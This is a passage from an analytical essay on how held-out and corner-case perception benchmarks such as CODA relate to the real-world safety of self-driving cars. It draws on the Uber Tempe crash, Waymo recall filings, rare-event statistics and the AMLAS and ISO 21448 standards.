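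When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 m away and could no longer stop within its braking limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid hard braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Perception was only one of several causes of the crash. The safety operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Uber's system also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming ideal sensors, and that braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

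In CODA's terms, the woman walking beside a bicycle in the Uber crash was an unusual instance of a known class. A detector that put a well-fitting box around her would get full credit in CODA's main score whether it called her a vehicle or a bicycle. The software failed at a later step that this score does not test. The crash also weakens the argument from sensor fusion and tracking, because the car had both. Its category for unnamed objects did not help, because the planning software assumed that unnamed objects would not move. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes.

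### Waymo's defect reports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has reported several defects to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Such a report accompanies a safety recall, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update and is unrelated to the detection metric called recall.

In May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that together made such a collision possible: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface; the pole was in the car's intended path; there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid; and the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". Waymo does not define this score, which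 presumably estimates how harmful a collision would be. The software had detected the pole but misjudged it. Poles are ordinary objects and one of the 19 Cityscapes classes, though this one was in an unusual place.

Waymo's collisions with chains and gates are closer to what the datasets test. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and its *PE24016 Open Resume* cites crashes with gates, chains and parked vehicles. A year later, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles. It lists seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more with similar barriers by December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the object, so it is unclear how many were missed detections. Waymo says an update, which reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024, made such collisions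 much less likely.

A chain across a driveway would be hard for the class-free methods too. A chain 1 cm thick would be about one pixel high at 20 m in images from the Lost and Found cameras. A lidar pipeline that discards small groups of points, as CODA's does, might discard the chain.

Later filings mostly concern scenes that a vehicle perceived but mishandled:

- **Flooded road.** In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded by restricting where and when its cars operate while it developed a permanent fix.
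- **Freeway construction.** In April and May 2026, cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on six occasions, and seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gives two possible causes, which may have combined: the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave priority to avoiding other hazards.
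- **School buses.** Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus drove on while its red lights were still flashing, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

An earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, describes a prediction error like the one in Tempe. In December 2023, a Waymo car made contact with a pickup truck being towed backwards. The report identifies the risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's future motion.

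In the construction cases, boxes around objects may give a car little of the information it needs. On CODA, a detector gets credit for boxing each traffic cone, but a driver also has to understand that a row of cones closes a lane.

Some of these faults returned after a fix. All of Waymo's driverless vehicles had the construction update by 29 June 2026, but in November California barred the company's cars from freeways after more of them had entered active construction zones (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo then filed two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions. The other follows a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's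 directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car had trouble responding correctly over several seconds, which no test on single images would reveal. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA is also investigating whether the school bus update worked, since most of the violations came after it.

These documents show that unusual objects and scenes can cause deployed systems to fail, but not how often this happens. They don't include mileage or the number of unusual objects that the cars handled correctly. They also cover only failures that someone noticed and considered serious enough to report.

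### What a fleet's crash rate can show

Waymo says its technology outperforms comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces crashes with injuries, but The Straits Times quotes no figures for this claim. A sound comparison would use human drivers on the same kinds of road, count crashes of the same severity for both groups, and correct for the minor crashes that people do not report.

Even a sound comparison of injury crash rates would be weak evidence of how well vehicles handle unusual objects. None of the 16 reported collisions with chains and gates injured anyone, so they don't affect Waymo's injury crash rate. A fleet can be much safer than human drivers overall and still handle a rare kind of obstacle badly. Human drivers have trouble with such obstacles too. Pinggera and colleagues cite about 150 deaths in the United States in 2011 from accidents involving lost cargo. The relevant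 comparison is the rate of such accidents per mile for the fleet and for human drivers.

A fleet's crash rate also depends on more than perception. Waymo keeps its cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding, has halted freeway driving while it works on a fix, and uses remote staff to assist cars. A low crash rate therefore doesn't show how well the perception system would perform without these measures.

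Still, the ordinary operation of vehicles in traffic is some evidence against taking the CODA scores literally. Barriers and cones are common in cities, and a car that missed seven out of eight of them would soon hit one. Fleets of thousands of cars could hardly operate this way, so they must detect common unlisted objects much better than the detectors in the 2022 experiment did.

### What carries over from dataset to road

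The number of collisions with unusual objects per kilometre depends on three quantities:

collisions per km = λ · [m + (1 − m) · w]

Here λ is the number of unusual objects in the vehicle's path per kilometre, m the share that the whole system does not detect in time, and w the share of detected objects that it handles wrongly. The datasets measure m, but only for one component in single frames. If the other sensors can only add detections, the system's miss rate on the same objects is at most the component's, and could be far lower.

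The Tempe crash and most of the Waymo filings concern objects that the system detected but handled wrongly, which the perception datasets do not measure. Suppose a system mishandles 5% of the objects it detects, and hits every object it misses or mishandles. Reducing its misses from 10% to 1% then lowers the share of objects it hits from 14.5% to about 6%, and even perfect detection leaves 5%. A higher score on an anomaly benchmark may therefore improve safety less than it appears to.

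The cause of a performance drop carries over to real traffic better than its size does. A detector that treats objects outside its class list as background will also do so in a car, so a developer who sees this on CODA has a good reason to add a channel that detects obstacles without classifying them. The developer cannot infer from the drop how many collisions would happen without that channel.

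Scores for deployed perception systems would help show whether the drops predict failures in traffic, but the published comparisons on Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan list research methods, not the software of any robotaxi fleet. The closest equivalent is the Daimler prototype from 2016, which its developers scored on a dataset they had helped build. Commercial secrecy may be one reason for the lack of scores, and sensor differences are another. CODA's recordings come from other companies' sensors, so a low score would partly measure domain shift, and software that expects several cameras and a lidar could not run on the single photographs in RoadAnomaly21.

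## What can a safety argument claim from held-out and corner-case scores?

A safety argument is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe, in which stated evidence supports each claim. For a perception model, the simplest version has four steps:

1. The model found 99% of the objects in a held-out test set.
2. So it will find about 99% of the objects on the road.
3. So its perception is good enough.
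4. So the vehicle is safe to operate.

Step 2 holds for new recordings of the same kind if the team sampled them well, but the road presents a wider range of conditions. The ones that matter are those the system is designed to work in, such as certain places, weather and times of day, which engineers call its operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can specify an ODD in full detail, because the combinations of road layout, light, texture and objects are practically endless. A test set is therefore a sample from a domain that the developer can describe only roughly.

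Step 3 compares an average with an unstated requirement. The average also treats all errors alike, although mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Safety engineering usually defines risk as an event's frequency multiplied by its severity, and a standard score leaves out severity.

Step 4 leaves out the rest of the vehicle. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch use the cause-and-effect model from ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the system is broken. In it, something in the scene exposes a weakness of the perception model, which then gives a wrong output that may or may not lead to dangerous behaviour. Their example is a new kind of road sign that orders drivers to stop. A perception model that misses the sign could send the car into a junction, but one that mistakes it for another sign meaning "stop" does no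 harm.

### An overall score and the rare objects in it

Let w be the share of rare objects among all the objects that a vehicle needs to detect. Overall recall is then a weighted average of the recall on common and on rare objects:

R = (1 − w) · r_common + w · r_rare

Suppose a detector finds 99% of common objects and 10% of rare ones. If one object in 1,000 is rare, its overall recall is 0.999 × 99% + 0.001 × 10%, or 98.9%. If it also found 99% of the rare objects, its recall would be 99.0%. The table gives results for other values of w, the fraction of objects that are rare, and for a test set of 10,000 independent objects. The chance that the test set contains no rare object is (1 − w)^10,000.

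| Share of rare objects | Overall recall | Rare objects expected in the test | Chance that the test has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98.11% | 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.91% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.00% | 0.1 | 90% |

Recall on rare objects cannot be estimated from the overall score. With 10,000 objects, a measured recall of 99% has a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. Solving the equation for r_rare divides that margin by w, the share of objects that are rare. If one object in 1,000 is rare, the margin grows to about 200 points, which is useless for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 100%.

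The example overstates how well ordinary test sets measure performance on rare objects, because it assumes that those objects have labels. SODA10M has no label for a sofa in the lane, so detecting or missing one doesn't change the detector's recall. For such objects, w is zero in the test set, even if the camera car passed many of them.

Whether the hidden misses matter depends on how much harm they do. Out of a million objects, the detector in the example would miss 9,990 common ones and 900 rare ones. If a missed rare object did about eleven times as much harm on average as a missed common one, misses of rare objects would cause half of the harm, although only one object in a thousand is rare. The true factor is unknown but could well be large. Many misses of common objects are probably harmless because the missed car is far away or is detected in the next frame, whereas a detector that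 has learned to ignore an object keeps missing it. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) calls the rarity of safety-critical events the root cause of the safety problem in developing these vehicles.

Abrecht and colleagues recommend scoring subsets of the data separately, and say the subsets need not follow the proportions found on the road. A developer can then see low recall on rare objects, if they have enough examples of them.

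### How many rare objects are enough

Suppose a developer collects n rare objects and the detector finds all of them. If its true miss rate on such objects is p, the probability of n finds in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The largest miss rate that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and is approximately 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. Thirty rare objects without a miss therefore leave a miss rate of up to 10% possible, and 300 leave 1%. If one object in 10,000 is rare, a developer would have to label about three million objects from unselected driving to get those 300.

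The same rule applies to a test set that contains no rare objects. If none of 10,000 independently sampled objects is rare, rare objects probably make up less than about 1 in 3,300 of all objects. This limits how often they occur, but the detector's recall on them could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

The rule requires independent samples, which driving recordings rarely supply. Imagine a method that missed nothing in the test recordings of Lost and Found. What that would prove depends on how one counts them:

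| What counts as one independent sample | n | Largest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| a frame, in the released files | 1,203 | 0.25% |
| a sequence | 61 | 5% |
| a kind of object, as the makers count them | 35 | 8% |
| a scene, as Chan and colleagues count them | 13 | 21% |

The right row depends on the claim. The first row fits a claim about more frames from the same drives, which a safety argument doesn't need. The last row fits a claim about obstacles in new places. The third fits a claim about new kinds of object, but even that row is generous, because the researchers chose the 35 kinds themselves instead of drawing them at random from everything that falls onto roads.

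### Why a corner-case score is not a failure rate

Corner-case datasets get around the shortage of rare objects by choosing them on purpose. This is enough to prove that failures exist. A single clear miss refutes the claim that a detector finds everything that could block the road, and the detectors tested on CODA missed thousands of objects. But a safety argument also needs to know how often such misses will happen. Among all the objects that a vehicle needs to detect, the share that are both rare and missed is

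w · (1 − r_rare)

and a corner-case dataset supplies neither factor.

The first factor, w, is missing because the scenes were deliberately chosen. A detector that misses 90% of rare objects gets the same corner-case score whether one object in 1,000 is rare or one in 100,000, but it misses 900 rare objects per million objects in the first case and nine in the second.

The benchmark's recall doesn't directly give the second factor, because it is measured only on the objects chosen for the dataset. Suppose a detector finds 70% of the unusual objects on real roads, and a team builds a dataset from every object it missed and one in ten of those it found. Out of 1,000 unusual objects, the team keeps 300 misses and 70 finds, so the detector's recall on the dataset is 19%. Abrecht and colleagues note that not every rare case is difficult, even when the model has never seen anything like it. A random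 sample of rare objects would include the easy ones.

The score also depends on the mix of objects in the dataset. A detector that finds 5% of traffic cones and 40% of animals scores 8.5% on a set with nine cones for every animal, and 36.5% on a set with the proportions reversed. CODA's score therefore largely reflects how well a detector finds roadworks equipment.

### The 1,057 scenes from ONCE

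Li and colleagues kept 0.1% of ONCE's million scenes for CODA, but that figure cannot serve as an estimate of w, partly because it is a share of scenes rather than objects. The 1,057 scenes contain 4,413 labelled corner cases, and calculating their share of objects would also require the number of ordinary objects in all million scenes.

A bigger problem is that the automatic filter can discard real corner cases, so 1,057 is at best a lower limit. Li and colleagues also tested how the filter's settings affect the number of scenes, using the 1,057 already in the dataset. With the chosen settings, the pipeline proposed at least one object in 1,040 of them. When they allowed proposals to overlap much less with background such as road and buildings, that number fell to 308. A stricter filter would thus have given a "rate" closer to 0.03% from the same million scenes. The test can't measure how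 many scenes a looser filter would have added, because it didn't include the scenes that had been dropped.

The figure also depends on the place and on how corner cases are defined. Li and colleagues say that most of the recordings they searched come from well-regulated urban areas, which contain few corner cases. Even within CODA, the selected scenes average 1.3 corner cases each in the KITTI part and 8.4 in the nuScenes part. On the same road, w is smaller for a detector that has traffic cones on its class list.

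A modest amount of extra labelling would have produced a usable estimate of how often the cars that recorded ONCE met corner cases. If reviewers had checked 10,000 randomly chosen scenes out of the roughly 900,000 that the filter dropped and found no corner case, the 3/n rule would limit the number overlooked to about 270. If they had found three, the number overlooked would likely be between roughly 60 and 800. A robotaxi fleet in another country would still need its own count.

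Simulation can produce a failure rate directly, but that rate depends on how often the researchers assume each situation occurs. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) estimates the probability that a measure of safety falls below a threshold, given an assumed distribution of traffic situations. If that distribution leaves out hazards such as a sofa on the road, the estimate doesn't account for them.

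### What AMLAS and ISO 21448 require

Safety engineers have methods that do not rely on one average score. One is AMLAS, which a University of York programme set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Developers who follow it build a safety argument for a machine-learning component alongside the component itself. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency brake, counts 34 items of evidence that the AMLAS process produces.

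AMLAS starts with requirements, which must concern the outputs that matter for safety, "not just generic performance measures", and be specific enough to test. One example allows a box around a pedestrian to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. Another requires at least 93% accuracy in detecting whether anyone is present in a defined area. Because that accuracy is an average, a further example requires the component to identify people whatever their pose.

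According to the guidance, machine-learning developers often leave requirements implicit in the training data, which is convenient when nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like. These implicit requirements barely cover rare events because such events hardly appear in the data. Developers still have to show, against explicit requirements, that the system controls the risk.

Under AMLAS, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To be relevant, for example, the data must have sensor positions representative of those on the vehicle. A carmaker that wanted to use a CODA score would have to explain why images from the KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE cameras are relevant to its own cameras. AMLAS allows data from other sources if the developer gives such reasons.

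Completeness is harder to show. The guidance's example is a road-sign classifier with 43 classes, used at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of occlusion. This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check would find no data for many of them, such as a half-covered 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning. The guidance accepts that complete coverage is impossible for most practical systems, and requires the developer to identify the gaps and argue that they do not matter. By the 3/n rule, showing that the miss rate is at most 1% in every combination would take 300 independent signs in each, or about five million in total. The grid also covers only conditions that someone thought of, such as heavy fog, so it leaves out objects that nobody expected.

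AMLAS also separates the verification data from the development data and from the developers' own test data. Its collectors are supposed to look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and the developers must not see the data. AMLAS suggests combinations that ordinary recordings will probably lack, such as a car driving on the wrong side of an icy road in fog and rain. Such a verification set is a corner-case set, and the share of failures in it depends on how hard the collectors looked for them. AMLAS requires a written justification for leaving out cases that nobody can reasonably record, such as a young child crossing in front of a fast car.

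ISO 21448 addresses the risk that test sets of this kind do not measure. According to Abrecht and colleagues, it distinguishes between known and unknown scenarios, and its clause 11 requires developers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to keep monitoring vehicles in the field, both to check their estimate of the remaining risk and to notice new risks as the world changes. Electric scooters are one such change. Many detection datasets were recorded before scooters became common, and Abrecht and colleagues expect detectors trained on these datasets to label the riders as pedestrians. In the equation above, clause 11 concerns the product of w, the miss rate and the severity of the outcome. Neither a held-out score nor a corner-case score measures that product, but records from vehicles in traffic at least include the frequency. ISO/PAS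 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, drew on the list of safety concerns that Abrecht and colleagues refine.

### How much of the claim survives the drop

Li and colleagues conclude from the results on CODA that truly reliable self-driving systems are "probably still far from reach". The drop is a decisive objection to the four-step argument, because it shows that a detector with a good held-out score can still miss objects on the road. The drop does not show that self-driving systems are unreliable, though. The detectors tested on CODA used single camera images and mostly had no class for the objects they missed, so their scores are weak evidence about the reliability of a vehicle with lidar and a second detection method.

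A milder response is to keep the held-out score but claim only that the model performs well in the conditions the test set sampled. Chan and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan. They worry that readers will mistake it for a safety guarantee, and they state that it "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". They add that it applies only to the training set-up it specifies and that its datasets are far too small to represent every possible type of anomaly. So an AuPRC of 96% on RoadAnomaly21 does not justify the broader claim that the performance drop undermined.

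Narrowing the claim works well for domain shift. A developer who has tested only in dry weather can claim safety only in dry weather, and the operator can keep the cars in the depot when it snows, much as Waymo restricted its cars after one drove into a flooded road. Narrowing works badly for unusual objects, because an operator can't restrict a service to streets where none will appear. A claim that holds only when nothing unusual is in the lane is true but of little use to the passenger. An anomaly detector in the vehicle could in principle notice unusual objects, but then the safety argument depends on how often the detector misses them.

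A vehicle can meet its safety requirements even if one component performs poorly, so a drop in a perception model's score is still relevant but does not by itself show that the vehicle is unsafe. Abrecht and colleagues point out that some cases, such as a mostly hidden pedestrian, may be impossible to learn from a single type of sensor. It would be unreasonable to require the camera alone to detect them.

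Even when the requirement is set for the whole vehicle, a safety argument still needs evidence about the parts. If the vehicle may miss no more than one obstacle in 1,000 and its lidar misses one in 50, the camera has to find at least 95% of the obstacles that the lidar misses. Neither the camera's recall on all obstacles nor its recall on CODA measures this. The ONCE part of CODA is an especially poor source for this number because its pipeline started from lidar points, so objects invisible to lidar got in only if they happened to share a scene with a visible one.

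AMLAS requires safety assessment to go beyond the system level, because analyzing the model's outputs can reveal failures that nobody anticipated when dividing up the requirements. Developers are supposed to pass these failures back to the system-level assessment, which may then rate a hazard as more serious. A finding that a detector treats barriers as background should be passed back in this way, whatever the detector's exact recall.

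The same arithmetic applies to evidence about the whole vehicle. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet hits an unusual object less than once per million kilometres, the fleet would have to drive three million kilometres without such a collision, with unchanged software and on the kinds of road it will use later. Large fleets can do this, but a developer cannot do so before the first cars go into service. Much of the evidence available at that stage comes from component tests, so their limits matter most then.

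### Training on the corner cases

Developers will want to train on public corner-case datasets, and they should, because a detector that has learned what a barrier looks like is better than one that hasn't. After that training, however, a score on the same dataset no longer measures how well the detector handles unfamiliar objects.

*AppleVLM* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving model that takes camera images, lidar data and navigation instructions and outputs a path. Its core is Janus Pro, a general vision-language model. Before training it to drive, Han, Wu and colleagues trained it further on CODA-LM, the question set about corner cases, and on DriveLM, which has questions about recorded and simulated driving scenes. They then scored it on CODA-LM. The scores below run from 1 to 100.

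| Model | General perception | Region perception | Driving suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus Pro, before further training | 25.9 | 52.1 | 30.9 |
| AppleVLM, based on Janus Pro | 73.1 | 59.1 | 85.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, before further training | 28.2 | 19.3 | 42.1 |
| Two further-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 | 69.0 and 72.1 | 57.6 and 58.7 | 84.3 and 83.4 |

The gains are very large in two of the three tasks. Han and colleagues attribute them to a better understanding of driving scenes, which is surely part of the explanation. But the three trained models finish within about four points of one another in every task, although Janus Pro started 33 points ahead of LLaVA-1.5 on region perception. This suggests that their scores depend more on the shared training data than on the models' broader abilities. The models may also have learned the style of the reference answers, which would help most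 where a stock phrase can earn points.

It is also unclear whether the training and test images were fully separated. Han and colleagues describe CODA-LM as 9,768 images, including its 500 test images, and do not mention a split. They say they follow the benchmark's scoring, so they may well have followed its split too. If they did not, the scores partly measure memorization of test images.

Even with a clean split, the result is a held-out score, which estimates how well the model would do on more images from the same source. Here, that source contains many cones, barriers and pushchairs. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case relative to the model's training data, so by their definition most of these objects are no longer corner cases for AppleVLM. The score supports the claim that the model can describe the kinds of object in CODA-LM, but the developer needs a new test for the next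 unfamiliar object.

Han and colleagues also tested the model outside CODA-LM, on driving routes through simulated towns. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for violations. It was 48.7 without the further training, 55.0 after training on CODA-LM alone, 56.6 after training on DriveLM alone, and 59.2 after training on both. The gains are larger than the variation between runs, which is about two points, so the training helped. But DriveLM, which was not built around corner cases, helped at least as much as CODA-LM, so the improvement is weak evidence that the model has become better at handling unusual situations in particular.

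AMLAS gives almost the same reason for keeping verification data secret. A developer can always find a model that avoids the failure on one particular example but may still fail on others of the same kind. A developer who sees three missed crates, adds crates to the training data and repeats the test without a miss cannot claim the 3/n bound, because the test objects are no longer independent of the model. Independence can also be lost to a lesser degree without any training on the test images. Abrecht and colleagues describe how information leaks from a hidden test set when teams submit one model after another and keep whichever scores best. They cite research in which this made the scores unreliable but left the ranking of models largely unchanged.

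Holding back whole kinds of object is a better test of how a model handles new ones. The CODA2022 competition did this with 14 classes. A separate score for these classes would be only slightly more informative than the pooled one. Even if a detector found every object in them, and the 14 classes were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate for new kinds of object would be 19%. A developer needs a steady supply of new kinds, as in the planned editions of Fishyscapes Web.

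### An overclaim, rewritten

A developer might say in a product presentation, "Our detector achieves 99% recall, so it perceives the road reliably and is safe to deploy." In this invented example, the detector found 9,900 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles within 60 m in 400 held-out drives, all recorded with the vehicle's own camera in dry weather and daylight in five cities. Because the results vary between drives, the margin of error is half a percentage point instead of the 0.2 points that 10,000 independent objects would allow. At the chosen threshold, the detector drew one false box per 200 images. It found 50 of 500 unusual objects in a separate set, picked from other recordings because they looked difficult. The vehicle also has a lidar system for detecting obstacles without classifying them.

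Each part of the statement needs a different repair:

- **"99% recall"** needs the classes, the distance, the conditions, the margin and the false alarms.
- **"Perceives the road"** has to shrink to the labelled classes, and the result on unusual objects has to appear next to it as proof of failures, without being turned into a rate.
- **"Reliably"** has no meaning until someone states a requirement, so it goes.
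- **"Safe to deploy"** is a claim about the vehicle, which this evidence cannot support. In its place, the statement should name the part of the vehicle that has to cover what the detector misses.

The result is longer and less impressive:

> In dry daytime drives with this camera in the five test cities, the detector found 99.0% (± 0.5) of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles within 60 m, with one false box per 200 images. We expect similar results on new drives of the same kind. The test had no labels for other objects. The detector missed 450 of 500 unusual objects in a separate set, chosen because they looked difficult. The missed objects included pallets, animals and an overturned trailer. We do not know how often our vehicles will meet such objects, or what share of those the detector would miss. For objects outside the detector's classes, the safety argument relies on the lidar system,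 which has its own requirements and tests. We make no claim about night, rain or other cities.

If the vehicle had no lidar, the developer would have to delete the sentence about lidar, and the safety argument would not cover a pallet in the lane.
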